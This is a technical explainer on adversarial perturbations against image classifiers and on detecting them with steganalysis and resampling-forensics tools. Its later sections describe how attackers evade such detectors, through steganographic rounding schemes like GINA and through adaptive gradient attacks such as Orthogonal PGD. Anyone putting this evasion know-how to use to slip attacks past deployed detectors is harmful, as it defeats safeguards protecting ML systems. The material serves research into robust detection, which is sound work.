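# Detecting adversarial images through statistical traces of resizing and frequency filtering

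## Adversarial images and the statistics of resized and filtered pictures

An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it but a person notices little or nothing. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered picture and the original. It is usually faint, changing pixels across the whole picture by a few grey levels out of 255. But ordinary photographs have strong statistical regularities, and even a faint change can disturb them enough for a detector to measure.

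Resizing and filtering complicate detection because they also leave statistical traces. Most classifiers accept pictures of only one fixed size, so nearly every picture is resized before it is classified. A detector has to distinguish the traces of an attack from those of ordinary processing, and an attacker can try to disguise an attack as ordinary processing.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

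An image classifier turns pixel values into a score for each class. During training, a loss function $J(x,y)$ measures how badly the scores for image $x$ fit the correct label $y$, and the model's weights are adjusted to reduce this loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J(x,y)$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these rates in one pass.

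The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Such a small step can be enough because its effects add up across pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixel values, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", after the craft of hiding messages in innocent-looking data, because the model responds to a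 faint signal that lines up with its weights even when much stronger signals are present. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and showed that a step the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a step of a quarter of the brightness range made a simple classifier misread 99.9% of the test images.

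The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the step at a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{t},y)\big)\Big\}, \qquad x^{0}=x$$

The clipping keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and within the valid brightness range. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method with $\alpha$ set to one grey level, and with ten steps for an $\epsilon$ of 8. It reported that the iterated perturbations were much finer than those of FGSM and, at moderate $\epsilon$, fooled the classifier more often. The difference matters for detection because FGSM changes practically every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, whereas under BIM a pixel whose gradient changes sign between steps can end up with any change between $-\epsilon$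 and $+\epsilon$.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update but commonly starts from a random point inside the permitted range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD up to 100,000 times around single images and got very similar final losses from nearly every start. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. It became a standard test for defences.

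These three methods fix a budget $\epsilon$ and do as much damage as they can within it. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) instead look for the smallest change that produces an error. In *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), the attack replaces the classifier with a linear approximation at each round. It then takes the shortest step, in Euclidean length, that carries the image to the approximate boundary between classes (*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020), and stops once the label flips.

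The C&W attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), most commonly minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the squared Euclidean distance from the original picture. The second is a constant $c$ times the margin by which the correct class outscores the next-highest class, and it drops to zero once another class scores higher. A search finds the smallest $c$ that still causes an error. Smaller perturbations leave less for a detector to find, and Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) reported in *SpectralDefense* that DeepFool and C&W were especially hard to detect from the input picture alone.

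All five attacks need a model's gradients, but not necessarily the target model's. Kurakin and colleagues note that a perturbation computed on one network often fools another, so an attacker can use the gradients of a substitute model.

### Why noise stands out in a photograph

In a photograph, a pixel's value can be predicted fairly well from its neighbours, because most surfaces change brightness gradually and the lens spreads each point of light over several sensor cells. Farid's *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection* explains that most digital cameras also record only one of the three colours at each pixel and estimate the other two from nearby samples, which further correlates neighbouring values.

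In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) applied an old idea from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. One can estimate an untouched pixel from its surroundings, and an altered pixel deviates from that estimate. For example, in a row of five pixels with the values 100, 102, 104, 106, 108, each inner pixel equals the mean of its two neighbours. If that mean is used as the prediction, the high-pass residual (what remains after subtracting the smooth content) is zero. Adding a perturbation of +3, −3, +3, −3, +3 changes the row to 103, 99, 107, 103, 111 and the residuals of the inner pixels to −6, +6, −6. These residuals are twice the perturbation at each inner pixel and contain nothing of the row's slope.

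Alternating signs produce the largest residual. If the signs were independent from pixel to pixel, the typical residual would be about $1.22\,\epsilon$. If the perturbation raised all five pixels by 3, the residual would stay at zero. The residual therefore measures how rough a perturbation is, and a smooth perturbation can be fairly large without showing up in it.

The Fourier transform makes "rough" and "smooth" precise. It rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, each with its own direction and spatial frequency, meaning the number of cycles that fit across the picture. For one colour channel $X$ of $N$ by $N$ pixels, the coefficient of the wave with frequencies $l$ and $k$ is

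$$F(l,k) = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} X(m,n)\; e^{-2\pi i (lm+kn)/N}$$

Each Fourier coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of a wave and whose phase gives the position of its crests. The magnitudes together form the Fourier spectrum. Shifting the whole picture sideways, with pixels that leave at one edge re-entering at the other, changes the phases but not the magnitudes. This makes the spectrum convenient for detecting a pattern whose position in the picture is unknown.

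Photographs are strongest at low frequencies. A low-pass filter keeps those frequencies and weakens the rest, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Averaging with weights ¼, ½, ¼ along a row is a simple low-pass filter. It multiplies a wave that advances by an angle $\omega$ per pixel by $(1+\cos\omega)/2$, which is 1 for a constant row and 0 for the fastest alternation. Subtracting the mean of the two neighbours from each pixel multiplies the same wave by $1-\cos\omega$. This factor is 2 at the fastest alternation, which is why ±3 became ±6 in the example above.

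Harder and colleagues cite work by Yin and others, who observed that adversarial perturbations can affect other frequencies as well as high ones.

### Resizing, one pixel at a time

To resize a picture, a program lays a new grid over the old one and computes a value for each new pixel. Along one row it does three things:

1. It finds where new pixel $j$ falls on the old grid, at position $s_j = r j$. Here $r$ is the scaling ratio, the source's side length divided by the resized image's. (Many libraries shift the grid by a fraction of a pixel, which does not affect the argument.)
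2. It weights the old pixels around that position according to their distance $t$ from it. The weighting rule $\varphi(t)$ is the interpolation kernel.
3. It adds up the weighted values and rounds the sum to a whole grey level.

In a formula:

$$y(j) = \mathrm{round}\Big(\sum_i \varphi\big(|s_j - i|\big)\, x(i)\Big)$$

For a whole picture, the program usually does this along the rows and then along the columns. The common kernels differ in how many neighboring pixels they use.

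| Kernel | Weight at distance $t$ | Old pixels used per row |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | $1$ for $t<\tfrac12$, otherwise $0$ | 1 |
| Bilinear | $1-t$ for $t<1$, otherwise $0$ | 2 |
| Bicubic | $\tfrac32t^3-\tfrac52t^2+1$ for $t\le1$; $-\tfrac12t^3+\tfrac52t^2-4t+2$ for $1<t<2$; otherwise $0$ | 4 |
| Lanczos | $\mathrm{sinc}(t)\,\mathrm{sinc}(t/3)$ for $t<3$, otherwise $0$ | 6 |

Here $\mathrm{sinc}(t)=\sin(\pi t)/(\pi t)$, and $\mathrm{sinc}(0)=1$. Some libraries use a different constant in the bicubic kernel, and the Lanczos weights need rescaling so that they add up to 1. In signal theory, the recommended kernel for shrinking a picture is the plain sinc, but Böhme and Kirchner (2012) point out in *Counter-Forensics* that it extends infinitely, while pictures are finite. The Lanczos kernel is a compromise that tapers the sinc to zero over three pixels.

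When a bilinear kernel doubles the length of the row 10, 20, 60, 40, it keeps the old values and inserts the mean of each adjacent pair between them.

| New pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Mean of its two neighbours | – | 15 | 27.5 | 40 | 45 | 50 | – |
| Residual | – | 0 | −7.5 | 0 | 15 | 0 | – |

The original row was jagged and hard to predict. In the enlarged row, every second pixel is exactly the mean of its neighbours, whatever the picture shows. The residual therefore drops to zero at every second pixel, and this periodic pattern appears as a sharp peak in its Fourier spectrum.

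Other enlargements work the same way, with longer periods. Enlarging by a factor of 1.5 places the new pixels at 0, ⅔, 1⅓, 2 and so on, so their offsets from the old grid repeat every three pixels. Four consecutive new values $y_0,\dots,y_3$ depend on only three old ones, so they must satisfy $y_1 = y_2 + (y_0-y_3)/3$, up to rounding. At 105% of the original size, the offsets repeat every 21 pixels.

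Unlike enlarging, shrinking produces fewer pixels than the original had, so the new pixels need not satisfy an exact relation. If the ratio is a whole number, every new pixel has the same offset, so there is no alternation to detect. Shrinking also skips pixels unless the program widens the kernel in proportion to the ratio. At a ratio of 4, a bilinear kernel of normal width uses at most two of every four pixels in a row. Image-scaling attacks exploit these gaps to hide one picture inside another until a system shrinks it.

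### How forensic analysts used the periodicity, and how others hid it

Image forensics researchers used these traces before adversarial images became a concern. Someone who pastes a person into a group photograph usually has to resize or rotate the pasted part, which leaves a periodic pattern in that part that the rest of the picture lacks. *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling* (Popescu and Farid, 2005) presents a detector based on this pattern.

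At the outset, the analyst knows neither the relation between neighbouring pixels nor which pixels follow it, and needs each to find the other. The expectation-maximisation algorithm starts with a provisional relation and estimates the probability that each pixel follows it. It then refits the relation by least squares, giving more weight to the likelier pixels, and repeats both steps. The method worked on uncompressed TIFF files and on JPEG and GIF files with minimal compression. This is a serious limitation because most pictures in circulation are JPEGs, and stronger compression overwrites the faint relations between neighbours.

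Kirchner and Böhme (2008), in *Hiding Traces of Resampling in Digital Images*, then showed how to resize a picture without leaving the periodic pattern. Böhme and Kirchner later described the procedure in detail. It splits the picture with a median filter, which replaces each pixel by the middle value of its neighbourhood, and treats the two parts separately:

- The smooth part goes through an ordinary resize and then through another median filter. Because this filter is not a weighted sum, it breaks the linear relations between neighbours.
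- The remaining fine detail goes through a resize in which each new pixel's position on the old grid receives a small random shift, so the offsets no longer repeat. An edge detector reduces the shifts near sharp edges, where they would show as visible jitter.

The finished picture is the sum of the two parts. In tests on up to 200 images, with the detector's threshold set to flag 1% of untouched pictures, detection fell substantially, although the detector still caught 10 to 20% of the treated images. For scaling, the treated images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30 to 40 decibels, measured against an ordinary resize. The typical error is roughly 8 grey levels at 30 decibels and 2.5 at 40. This may be acceptable to a forger, but an attacker whose whole perturbation is only a few grey levels can tolerate less error.

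Böhme and Kirchner suspected that the procedure might leave new traces of its own, and later researchers built detectors to find them. Random shifts remove the period, which defeats the detectors the disguise was designed against, but each new pixel in the detail layer is still a weighted mixture of old neighbours, and this changes the fine texture. Peng, Wu and Kang (2017), in *Revealing Traces of Image Resampling and Resampling Antiforensics*, list two earlier attempts. One used correlations between pixels at set distances, and the other used a large set of steganalysis features and performed very well. Their own detector applies high-pass filters in several directions, fits a model that predicts each residual value from the preceding ones, and passes the fitted coefficients and the residuals' histograms to a trained classifier. It detects ordinary and disguised resizing together, and it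 improved markedly on earlier detectors for shrunken pictures and for resized pictures under JPEG compression.

### Three places where resizing or filtering occurs

With adversarial images, what a detector can find depends on the point at which the resizing or filtering takes place.

Resizing may come before the attack, when someone shrinks or enlarges a photograph to the classifier's input size and then computes the perturbation. The interpolation kernel leaves traces in the resized picture, and the perturbation damages them. If the doubled row above receives an alternating perturbation of +2 and −2, the residuals that were zero become −4. A detector's performance can then depend on which kernel was used to resize the pictures, even though the kernel is unrelated to the attack.

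An attacker can also resize or filter only the perturbation, by enlarging a coarse one or applying a low-pass filter, and then add it to an untouched photograph. The perturbation itself is then smooth or periodic. For example, bilinear doubling turns +2, −2, +2 into +2, 0, −2, 0, +2, which adds nothing to the residual at every second pixel. This makes the residual smaller but may leave a periodic pattern that the photograph did not have.

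The third place is the victim's system, which shrinks or filters incoming images before the model sees them. A perturbation made without regard to this step may not survive it. Kurakin and colleagues measured this loss with a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the model classifies correctly after a transformation. In their most demanding test, they printed the images and photographed the printouts with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the model. An attacker who knows which resize the system applies can plan the perturbation around it. The detector also has an advantage in that case, because it can examine the full-size picture, including the pixels that the resize would discard.

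### Measuring a detector, and who it is measured against

A detector normally computes a score for each image and flags those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of untouched images that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a true positive rate means little unless it is reported with the false positive rate.

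The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

A detector with a high AUC can still be useless if adversarial images are rare. Suppose a service receives a million pictures a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches all 100 at a false positive rate of 1%. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about 99 in 100 alarms are wrong. Experiments usually test on equal numbers of adversarial and untouched images, which hides this problem. For practical use, the detection rate at a very low false positive rate is more informative than AUC, and it can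 differ widely between two detectors with the same AUC.

The other half of any result is the attacker. A static attacker takes no account of the detector. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and shapes the image to pass it, for example by replacing the loss $J$ in the attack with

$$J(x+\delta,\,y) - \lambda\, D(x+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $D$ is the detector's score and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. The same gradient steps then push towards a wrong label and a low detector score together.

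Papers do not always distinguish between an attacker who knows the classifier and one who also knows the detector. Schöttle and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and described this as the worst case for a defender. But their attacks were ordinary PGD and ignored the detector, so the attacker was static in the terms used here. The distinction matters because many published defences failed against attacks designed with the defence in mind, in a study by Tramèr and others cited by Harder and colleagues.

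In forensics, Böhme and Kirchner call a detector robust if it stays reliable under legitimate processing, such as compression or shrinking for a website, and secure if it stays reliable when someone deliberately conceals the traces. A robust detector is not necessarily secure, but a secure detector must be robust, because if saving a picture as a JPEG defeats the detector, an attacker can do that on purpose.

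## Detecting perturbations with tools for finding hidden messages

### Why a perturbation resembles a hidden message

In LSB matching, a well-known method of steganography, the sender stores one bit of the message in the lowest bit of each pixel value. If that bit differs from the message bit, the sender randomly raises or lowers the pixel value by 1. The result, like an adversarial image, is the original picture plus faint noise.

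*Steganalysis by Subtractive Pixel Adjacency Matrix* (Pevný, Bas and Fridrich, 2010) explains why added noise can be detected in photographs that are already noisy. A camera's sensor produces noise that is roughly independent from pixel to pixel, but the camera then interpolates colours, smooths and corrects the picture, and these steps mix the noise of neighbouring pixels. Noise added later has not been mixed in this way, so it can be distinguished from the camera's own. The difficulty depends on the source of the pictures, and scanned photographs, which are very noisy, are much harder to check than JPEG files.

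The analogy is limited because steganographers and attackers face different constraints. A steganographer must change enough pixels to carry the message but can choose which ones, while an attacker has no message to carry but must change pixels that influence the classifier. Schöttle and colleagues add that pictures with hidden messages form a separate class, whereas an attacker tries to move a picture from one natural class into another. If an attack turned a cat picture into a statistically perfect dog picture, there would be nothing to detect. Real attacks don't come close to this because the picture must still look like a cat.

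Schöttle and colleagues also expected detection to work best where classifiers do worst, since a larger perturbation is harder to classify correctly but deviates more from natural pictures. To test this, they predicted each pixel from its eight neighbours, labelled here by compass direction:

$$\hat{x} = \tfrac12\,(N+S+E+W) - \tfrac14\,(NE+NW+SE+SW)$$

Their detector's score is a weighted average of the differences $x-\hat{x}$, with less weight where the surroundings are uneven. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 MNIST training digits, and no untouched digit in their tests exceeded it. They then ran PGD on the 10,000 test digits against an ordinary model and one that its makers had retrained on adversarial images with the correct labels.

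| $\epsilon$, as a share of the brightness range | Detected, ordinary model | Detected, retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |

Against the retrained model, the attack had to use perturbations that change neighbouring pixels by more similar amounts, and these agree better with the prediction. But the model classified most of the undetected images correctly. With the detector in front of it, overall accuracy stayed at 96% or more for every $\epsilon$ up to 0.5.

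Perturbations are easy to detect in MNIST images because the digits sit on a plain background and an $\epsilon$ of 0.10 is about 25 grey levels, several times what an attack on a photograph needs. Detecting a change of two or three grey levels in a textured picture requires a more sensitive method than one predictor and one average.

### How SPAM and SRM turn a picture into numbers

In *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tried two such tools on photographs. Both turn a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, which a trained classifier uses to detect perturbations. SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix) produces 686 features, and the Spatial Rich Model (SRM) produces 34,671.

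Pevný and colleagues designed SPAM to detect LSB matching. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the difference between each pixel and the next one along a row, $A_j = x_j - x_{j+1}$. This is the simplest possible high-pass filter.
2. Keep only differences from −3 to 3. Pixel values are whole numbers, so seven values remain.
3. For every pair of successive differences, find how often each value comes next, that is, $\Pr(A_{j+2}=u \mid A_{j+1}=v,\ A_j=w)$.
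4. Do the same in all eight directions. Average the four horizontal and vertical tables into one and the four diagonal tables into another.

Each table has $7^3 = 343$ entries, and the two together give the 686 features.

In a row of pixels with values 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, subtracting each value from the one before it gives −1, −1, −1, −1, so a pair of −1s is always followed by another −1. A perturbation of +1, −1, +1, −1, +1 changes the row to 101, 100, 103, 102, 105 and the differences to 1, −3, 1, −3. Such zigzags are rare in the smooth parts of a photograph, so even a modest number of them across the whole picture measurably changes the tables.

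Pevný and colleagues worked with differences between pixels because the spread of these differences hardly depends on how bright the two pixels are. Replacing the 65,536 possible pairs of grey levels with 511 possible differences therefore loses little information. They also tried more elaborate filters, but none was consistently better, probably because the averaging in those filters distorts the noise that the detector relies on.

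SRM follows the same plan but uses 45 predictors, each of which leaves its own high-pass residual. Some residuals are linear, like the difference above. Others take the minimum or maximum of up to five linear residuals, which helps at edges. For example, where brightness jumps by 80 from left to right, the horizontal residual is 80 and hides any perturbation. The vertical residual is taken along the edge and stays small, so the minimum of the two selects it.

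SRM then quantises the residual by dividing each value by a step $q$, rounding the result and limiting it to the range from $-T$ to $T$. Finally, it counts how often each combination of four neighbouring values occurs. With $T=2$ there are five possible values and $5^4 = 625$ combinations, and the counts for all the predictors and several step sizes make up the 34,671 features.

Liu and colleagues classified images with an ensemble of Fisher linear discriminants (FLD). Each discriminant takes a random subset of the features and finds the weighted sum that best separates untouched from adversarial images. The ensemble then combines the discriminants' votes.

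### Giving more weight to the pixels an attack would change

SPAM and SRM treat all parts of a picture alike, although an attack may concentrate on some of them. The defender has the classifier and can work out which parts an attack would probably change. Liu and colleagues did this by choosing 100 target classes at random, computing the gradient towards each, scaling the gradients' absolute values to between 0 and 1, and averaging them. They called the result a modification probability map. For C&W and DeepFool, they ran the attack itself and used the size of its changes.

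Enhanced SRM (ESRM) uses this map to weight its counts. For each group of four residuals, it adds the largest modification probability among the four pixels, instead of adding 1 as plain SRM does. A group with the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 therefore adds 0.7, and a group whose pixels are all very unlikely to be modified adds almost nothing. The defender does not need the original image, because the adversarial image gives nearly the same map.

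The experiment used the classifier VGG-16 and 40,000 ImageNet photographs, with 25,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Liu and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same attack. The table gives the share of adversarial images detected, with ESRM's false positive rate in the last column.

| Attack | SPAM | SRM | ESRM | False positives, ESRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
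| FGSM, $\epsilon=2$ | 94.3% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| BIM, $\epsilon=2$ | 94.1% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 2.9% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% | 94.9% | 95.3% | 5.0% |
| C&W | 67.8% | 90.9% | 93.4% | 7.7% |

C&W was the hardest attack to detect, as expected from its small perturbations. SPAM also flagged 30% of unmodified images in the C&W test. The map helped most against C&W, cutting SRM's false positive rate from 11.9% to 7.7% while raising its detection rate.

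The reasoning behind the map does not fit FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ however small the gradient is. Yet adding the map to SPAM raised FGSM detection from 94.3% to 97.0%, so the map must also help in some other way.

These detectors are designed for a defender who knows which attack to expect. Liu and colleagues suggest running several detectors side by side, one for each common attack, but this raises the overall false alarm rate. With the four ESRM detectors in the table, between 7.7% and 17.5% of untouched pictures would trigger at least one.

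### Fainter attacks and a detector that learns its own filters

SRM is weak against attacks the defender did not expect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space*, tested it on ImageNet pictures attacked through a different classifier, ResNet-34. Its accuracy was 99.7% on PGD and 87.2% on C&W, but only 65.6% on DDN, another attack that looks for a very small perturbation. On SF, which limits the sum of all the changes, it was 53.4%, little better than guessing. When they trained SRM on one attack and tested it on another, accuracy was often around 50%.

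Chen and colleagues addressed this by also using evidence from outside the image. A very small perturbation usually moves the image only just across the boundary between classes, so the classifier gives the wrong label with low confidence. They trained a network with two branches, one for the pixels and one for a gradient that reflects this confidence. Its accuracy was 91.5% on DDN and 98.3% on SF. Removing the gradient branch reduced accuracy on DDN to 76.2%, and removing the pixel branch reduced accuracy on C&W from 96.1% to 68.5%.

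Steganalysis had also moved from hand-made features to neural networks. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) explains that earlier networks began with fixed filters, whereas SRNet learns its filters from examples. Ordinary object classifiers pool, meaning they average or merge neighbouring values, in their early layers. Pooling acts as a low-pass filter and would remove the faint noise that steganalysis depends on, so SRNet's first 12 convolutional layers don't use it. Gao (2021), in *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain*, combined hand-made filters with a neural network by feeding it SRM's noise maps together with the picture.

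Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, compared SRNet with two hand-made feature sets, SRM and a colour version, SCRMQ1. The attacks targeted EfficientNet-b0, a much newer classifier than VGG-16. They trained all three detectors on 15,651 pairs of original and FGSM images and set each detector's threshold to give a 5% false positive rate.

They also required adversarial images to have whole-number pixel values. Most attacks compute fractional values, but an image file stores whole grey levels, and careless rounding can destroy a faint perturbation. Their baseline rounds each value up or down so that the classifier still errs and the distortion stays low. After this step, PGD fooled EfficientNet-b0 on 88.0% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

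SRM detected 65.0% of these PGD images, SCRMQ1 81.2% and SRNet 93.3%. An attacker would have fooled both the classifier and SRNet only 5.9% of the time. SRNet also detected 94.5% of C&W images, although it was trained only on FGSM images with about three times the distortion.

Two of these findings disagree with earlier ones. Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce Liu and colleagues' results for SRM, and suggested that finer attacks or proper rounding might be the reason. Their detectors also generalized to unfamiliar attacks much better than SRM did in Chen and colleagues' tests. This may be partly because Bonnet and colleagues increased the FGSM perturbation for each training image only until the label changed, so their detectors saw faint examples as well as coarse ones.

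### Hiding a perturbation as a steganographer would

Bonnet and colleagues then used an idea from steganography to make attacks harder to detect. Modern steganography estimates how much changing each pixel would help a detector, and places the message where the sum of these estimates is low. Their attack computes a perturbation as usual, then applies the same idea when rounding it, choosing the whole-number changes that are hardest to detect and still produce an error.

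They compared three kinds of cost:

- HILL measures how much fine detail surrounds a pixel, using a high-pass filter and an average, and takes the reciprocal. A second average spreads the result over a wider area. Changes are cheap in texture and expensive in flat regions.
- MiPod estimates the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the noise around pixel $i$ and charges $\ell_i^2/\sigma_i^2$ for a change of $\ell_i$ grey levels. The formula comes from a statistical model of how likely the altered residual would be in an untouched picture.
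- GINA updates these costs as it goes. It divides each colour channel into four interleaved grids and processes the resulting 12 grids one after another, starting with green. If the changes already made nearby are mostly upwards, another upward change costs only a ninth as much, and likewise for downward changes.

A low cost alone does not fool the classifier, so the method has to balance two aims. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which brightening pixel value $i$ favours the wrong class over the right one. With MiPod's costs, the method looks for the changes that minimise

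$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\ell_i^2}{\sigma_i^2} - \lambda\, g_i\, \ell_i\right)$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to misclassification. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the method can solve for each pixel separately. The best change before rounding is $\lambda g_i \sigma_i^2/2$, so a pixel changes a lot if it influences the classifier and lies in a noisy area. The method tries different values of $\lambda$, checks each result on the real classifier, and keeps the smallest $\lambda$ that causes an error.

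A parameter $d$ limits how far the result can differ from the original attack by allowing only the $d$ whole numbers nearest the attack's own value. Suppose the original attack changes two pixels by 1.3 each, and $\lambda g_i$ is 0.05 at both. In a flat area with $\sigma_i^2 = 4$, the best change is 0.1, which rounds to 0. In a textured area with $\sigma_i^2 = 80$, it is 2. With $d=4$, the allowed values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, so both pixels get their best change. With $d=2$, only 1 and 2 are allowed, so the pixel in the flat area must change by 1, even though changes are easiest to detect there.

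The results below are for PGD against the ordinary version of EfficientNet-b0. The attack's success rate stayed at about 88% throughout. Distortion is the average Euclidean length of the perturbation in grey levels.

| Rounding method | $d$ | Distortion | Detected by SCRMQ1 | Detected by SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| HILL | 4 | 105 | 72.4% | 85.5% |
| MiPod | 4 | 114 | 72% | 82.6% |
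| GINA | 2 | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% |
| GINA | 4 | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% |

HILL and MiPod, which move the changes into texture, helped the attacker only a little. GINA helped much more. It changes neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so the perturbation is smoother and mostly cancels out in a high-pass residual. GINA also coordinates the changes across colour channels, which probably explains why SCRMQ1 failed to detect it. SCRMQ1 flagged 3.8% of GINA images, less than the 5% of untouched images it flags by mistake.

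GINA's images were much harder to detect, even though their distortion had nearly tripled, from 84 to 232. Across the 150,528 values of a picture, the typical change rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 of a grey level, which is still invisible. The size of a perturbation alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will find it.

Bonnet and colleagues report that an attacker using GINA with $d=2$ has a 69.9% chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet. However, that figure matches the results for $d=4$ in their table, where an 88.2% success rate times the 79.3% of images that SRNet missed gives 69.9%. The same calculation for $d=2$ gives about 49%. Even the lower figure is far above the baseline's 5.9% and supports their conclusion that steganography benefits the attacker more than the defender. A later version of the work, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, also calls steganographic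 perturbations an effective counter-forensics strategy.

### What retraining the detector could recover

These detectors were all trained only on FGSM images. The attacker had adapted to steganalysis in general, but Bonnet and colleagues left retraining the detectors on GINA images to future work.

Results from steganography suggest that retraining a detector could recover much of its lost accuracy. In *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2018) made hidden-message images that fooled a neural detector. A detector trained on such images caught them easily, because the extra changes had made them more distinctive. Retraining may not need much data. *StegGNN* (2026) proposes a new hiding method, which the detector SRNet identified with over 95% accuracy after retraining on about 100 pairs of images.

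SRNet's misses also do not prove that GINA removes every trace. *Stego Battlefield* (2026) tested eight detectors on methods that hide one picture inside another. SRNet's AUC was near 1.0 for some methods and 0.50 for others, while another network, StegNet, stayed above 0.94 on the same pictures. Yousfi's doctoral dissertation on steganalysis describes other networks that significantly outperformed SRNet after being trained first to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs and then to detect hidden messages.

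But an attacker can also respond to retraining. *CNN-based adversarial embedding for image steganography* (Tang et al., 2019) used a detector's gradients to adjust the embedding costs, which also weakened other detectors that were aware of the method. *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography* (Bernard, Pevný et al., 2019) repeated the contest over many rounds. In each round, the sender picked the version of each image that was hardest for the best detector so far. A neural detector's error rate rose from 7% to 20%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

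These studies concern hidden messages. An adversarial attacker has less freedom than someone hiding a message, because the perturbation must also fool a classifier. The outcome with GINA could therefore be better for the defender than in Bernard and colleagues' study.

### Attacks that use the detector's own gradients

GINA doesn't need access to the detector. An adaptive attacker with access usually follows the gradient of a combination of the classifier's loss and the detector's score, weighted by $\lambda$. When Chen and colleagues attacked their own two-branch detector this way, the C&W attack's success rate on ImageNet fell from 77.8% to 7.0%. They took this as evidence that the detector is hard to fool.

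It could also mean that the attack was weak. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe a common failure they call perturbation waste. The attack pushes the detector's score far below the threshold, where lowering it further doesn't help, while the classifier still gives the right label. A better $\lambda$ might prevent this, but the best value differs between images and can change during a single attack.

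A picture of only two pixels shows the difficulty. The attacker wants to lower both the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label, written $L$, and the detector's score $D$. Suppose that their gradients are

$$\nabla L = (3,\,1), \qquad \nabla D = (-1,\,0)$$

The two aims conflict, since brightening the first pixel raises the loss $L$ and lowers the detector's score $D$. A weighted-sum attack moves against $\nabla L + \lambda \nabla D$. With $\lambda = 1$ this lowers the loss but raises the score, and with $\lambda = 4$ it does the reverse. Only values of $\lambda$ between 3 and about 3.3 lower both, and in a real attack the gradients change at every step.

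Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent works on one aim at a time. While the classifier does not yet give the wrong label, the attack lowers $L$, but first removes from the step whatever would affect $D$:

$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla D}{\lVert \nabla D \rVert^2}\,\nabla D$$

Here this gives $(3,1) + 3\,(-1,0) = (0,1)$. The attack darkens the second pixel, which lowers the loss without changing the detector's score. Once the label is wrong, the attack instead lowers $D$ along a direction that does not affect $L$. Because it pursues one aim at a time, it needs no $\lambda$. In a real network, gradients are accurate only near the current image, so each step slightly disturbs the other aim, and the attack switches back whenever the label changes.

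Bryniarski and colleagues also tested a simpler variant that switches between the two aims without the orthogonal correction. Its steps can undo each other when the gradients point in opposite directions, but the corrected version was not always better. Against the Dense Layer Analysis detector, at a small $\epsilon$ and a false positive rate of 5%, the simple variant succeeded 83% of the time and the corrected version 37%.

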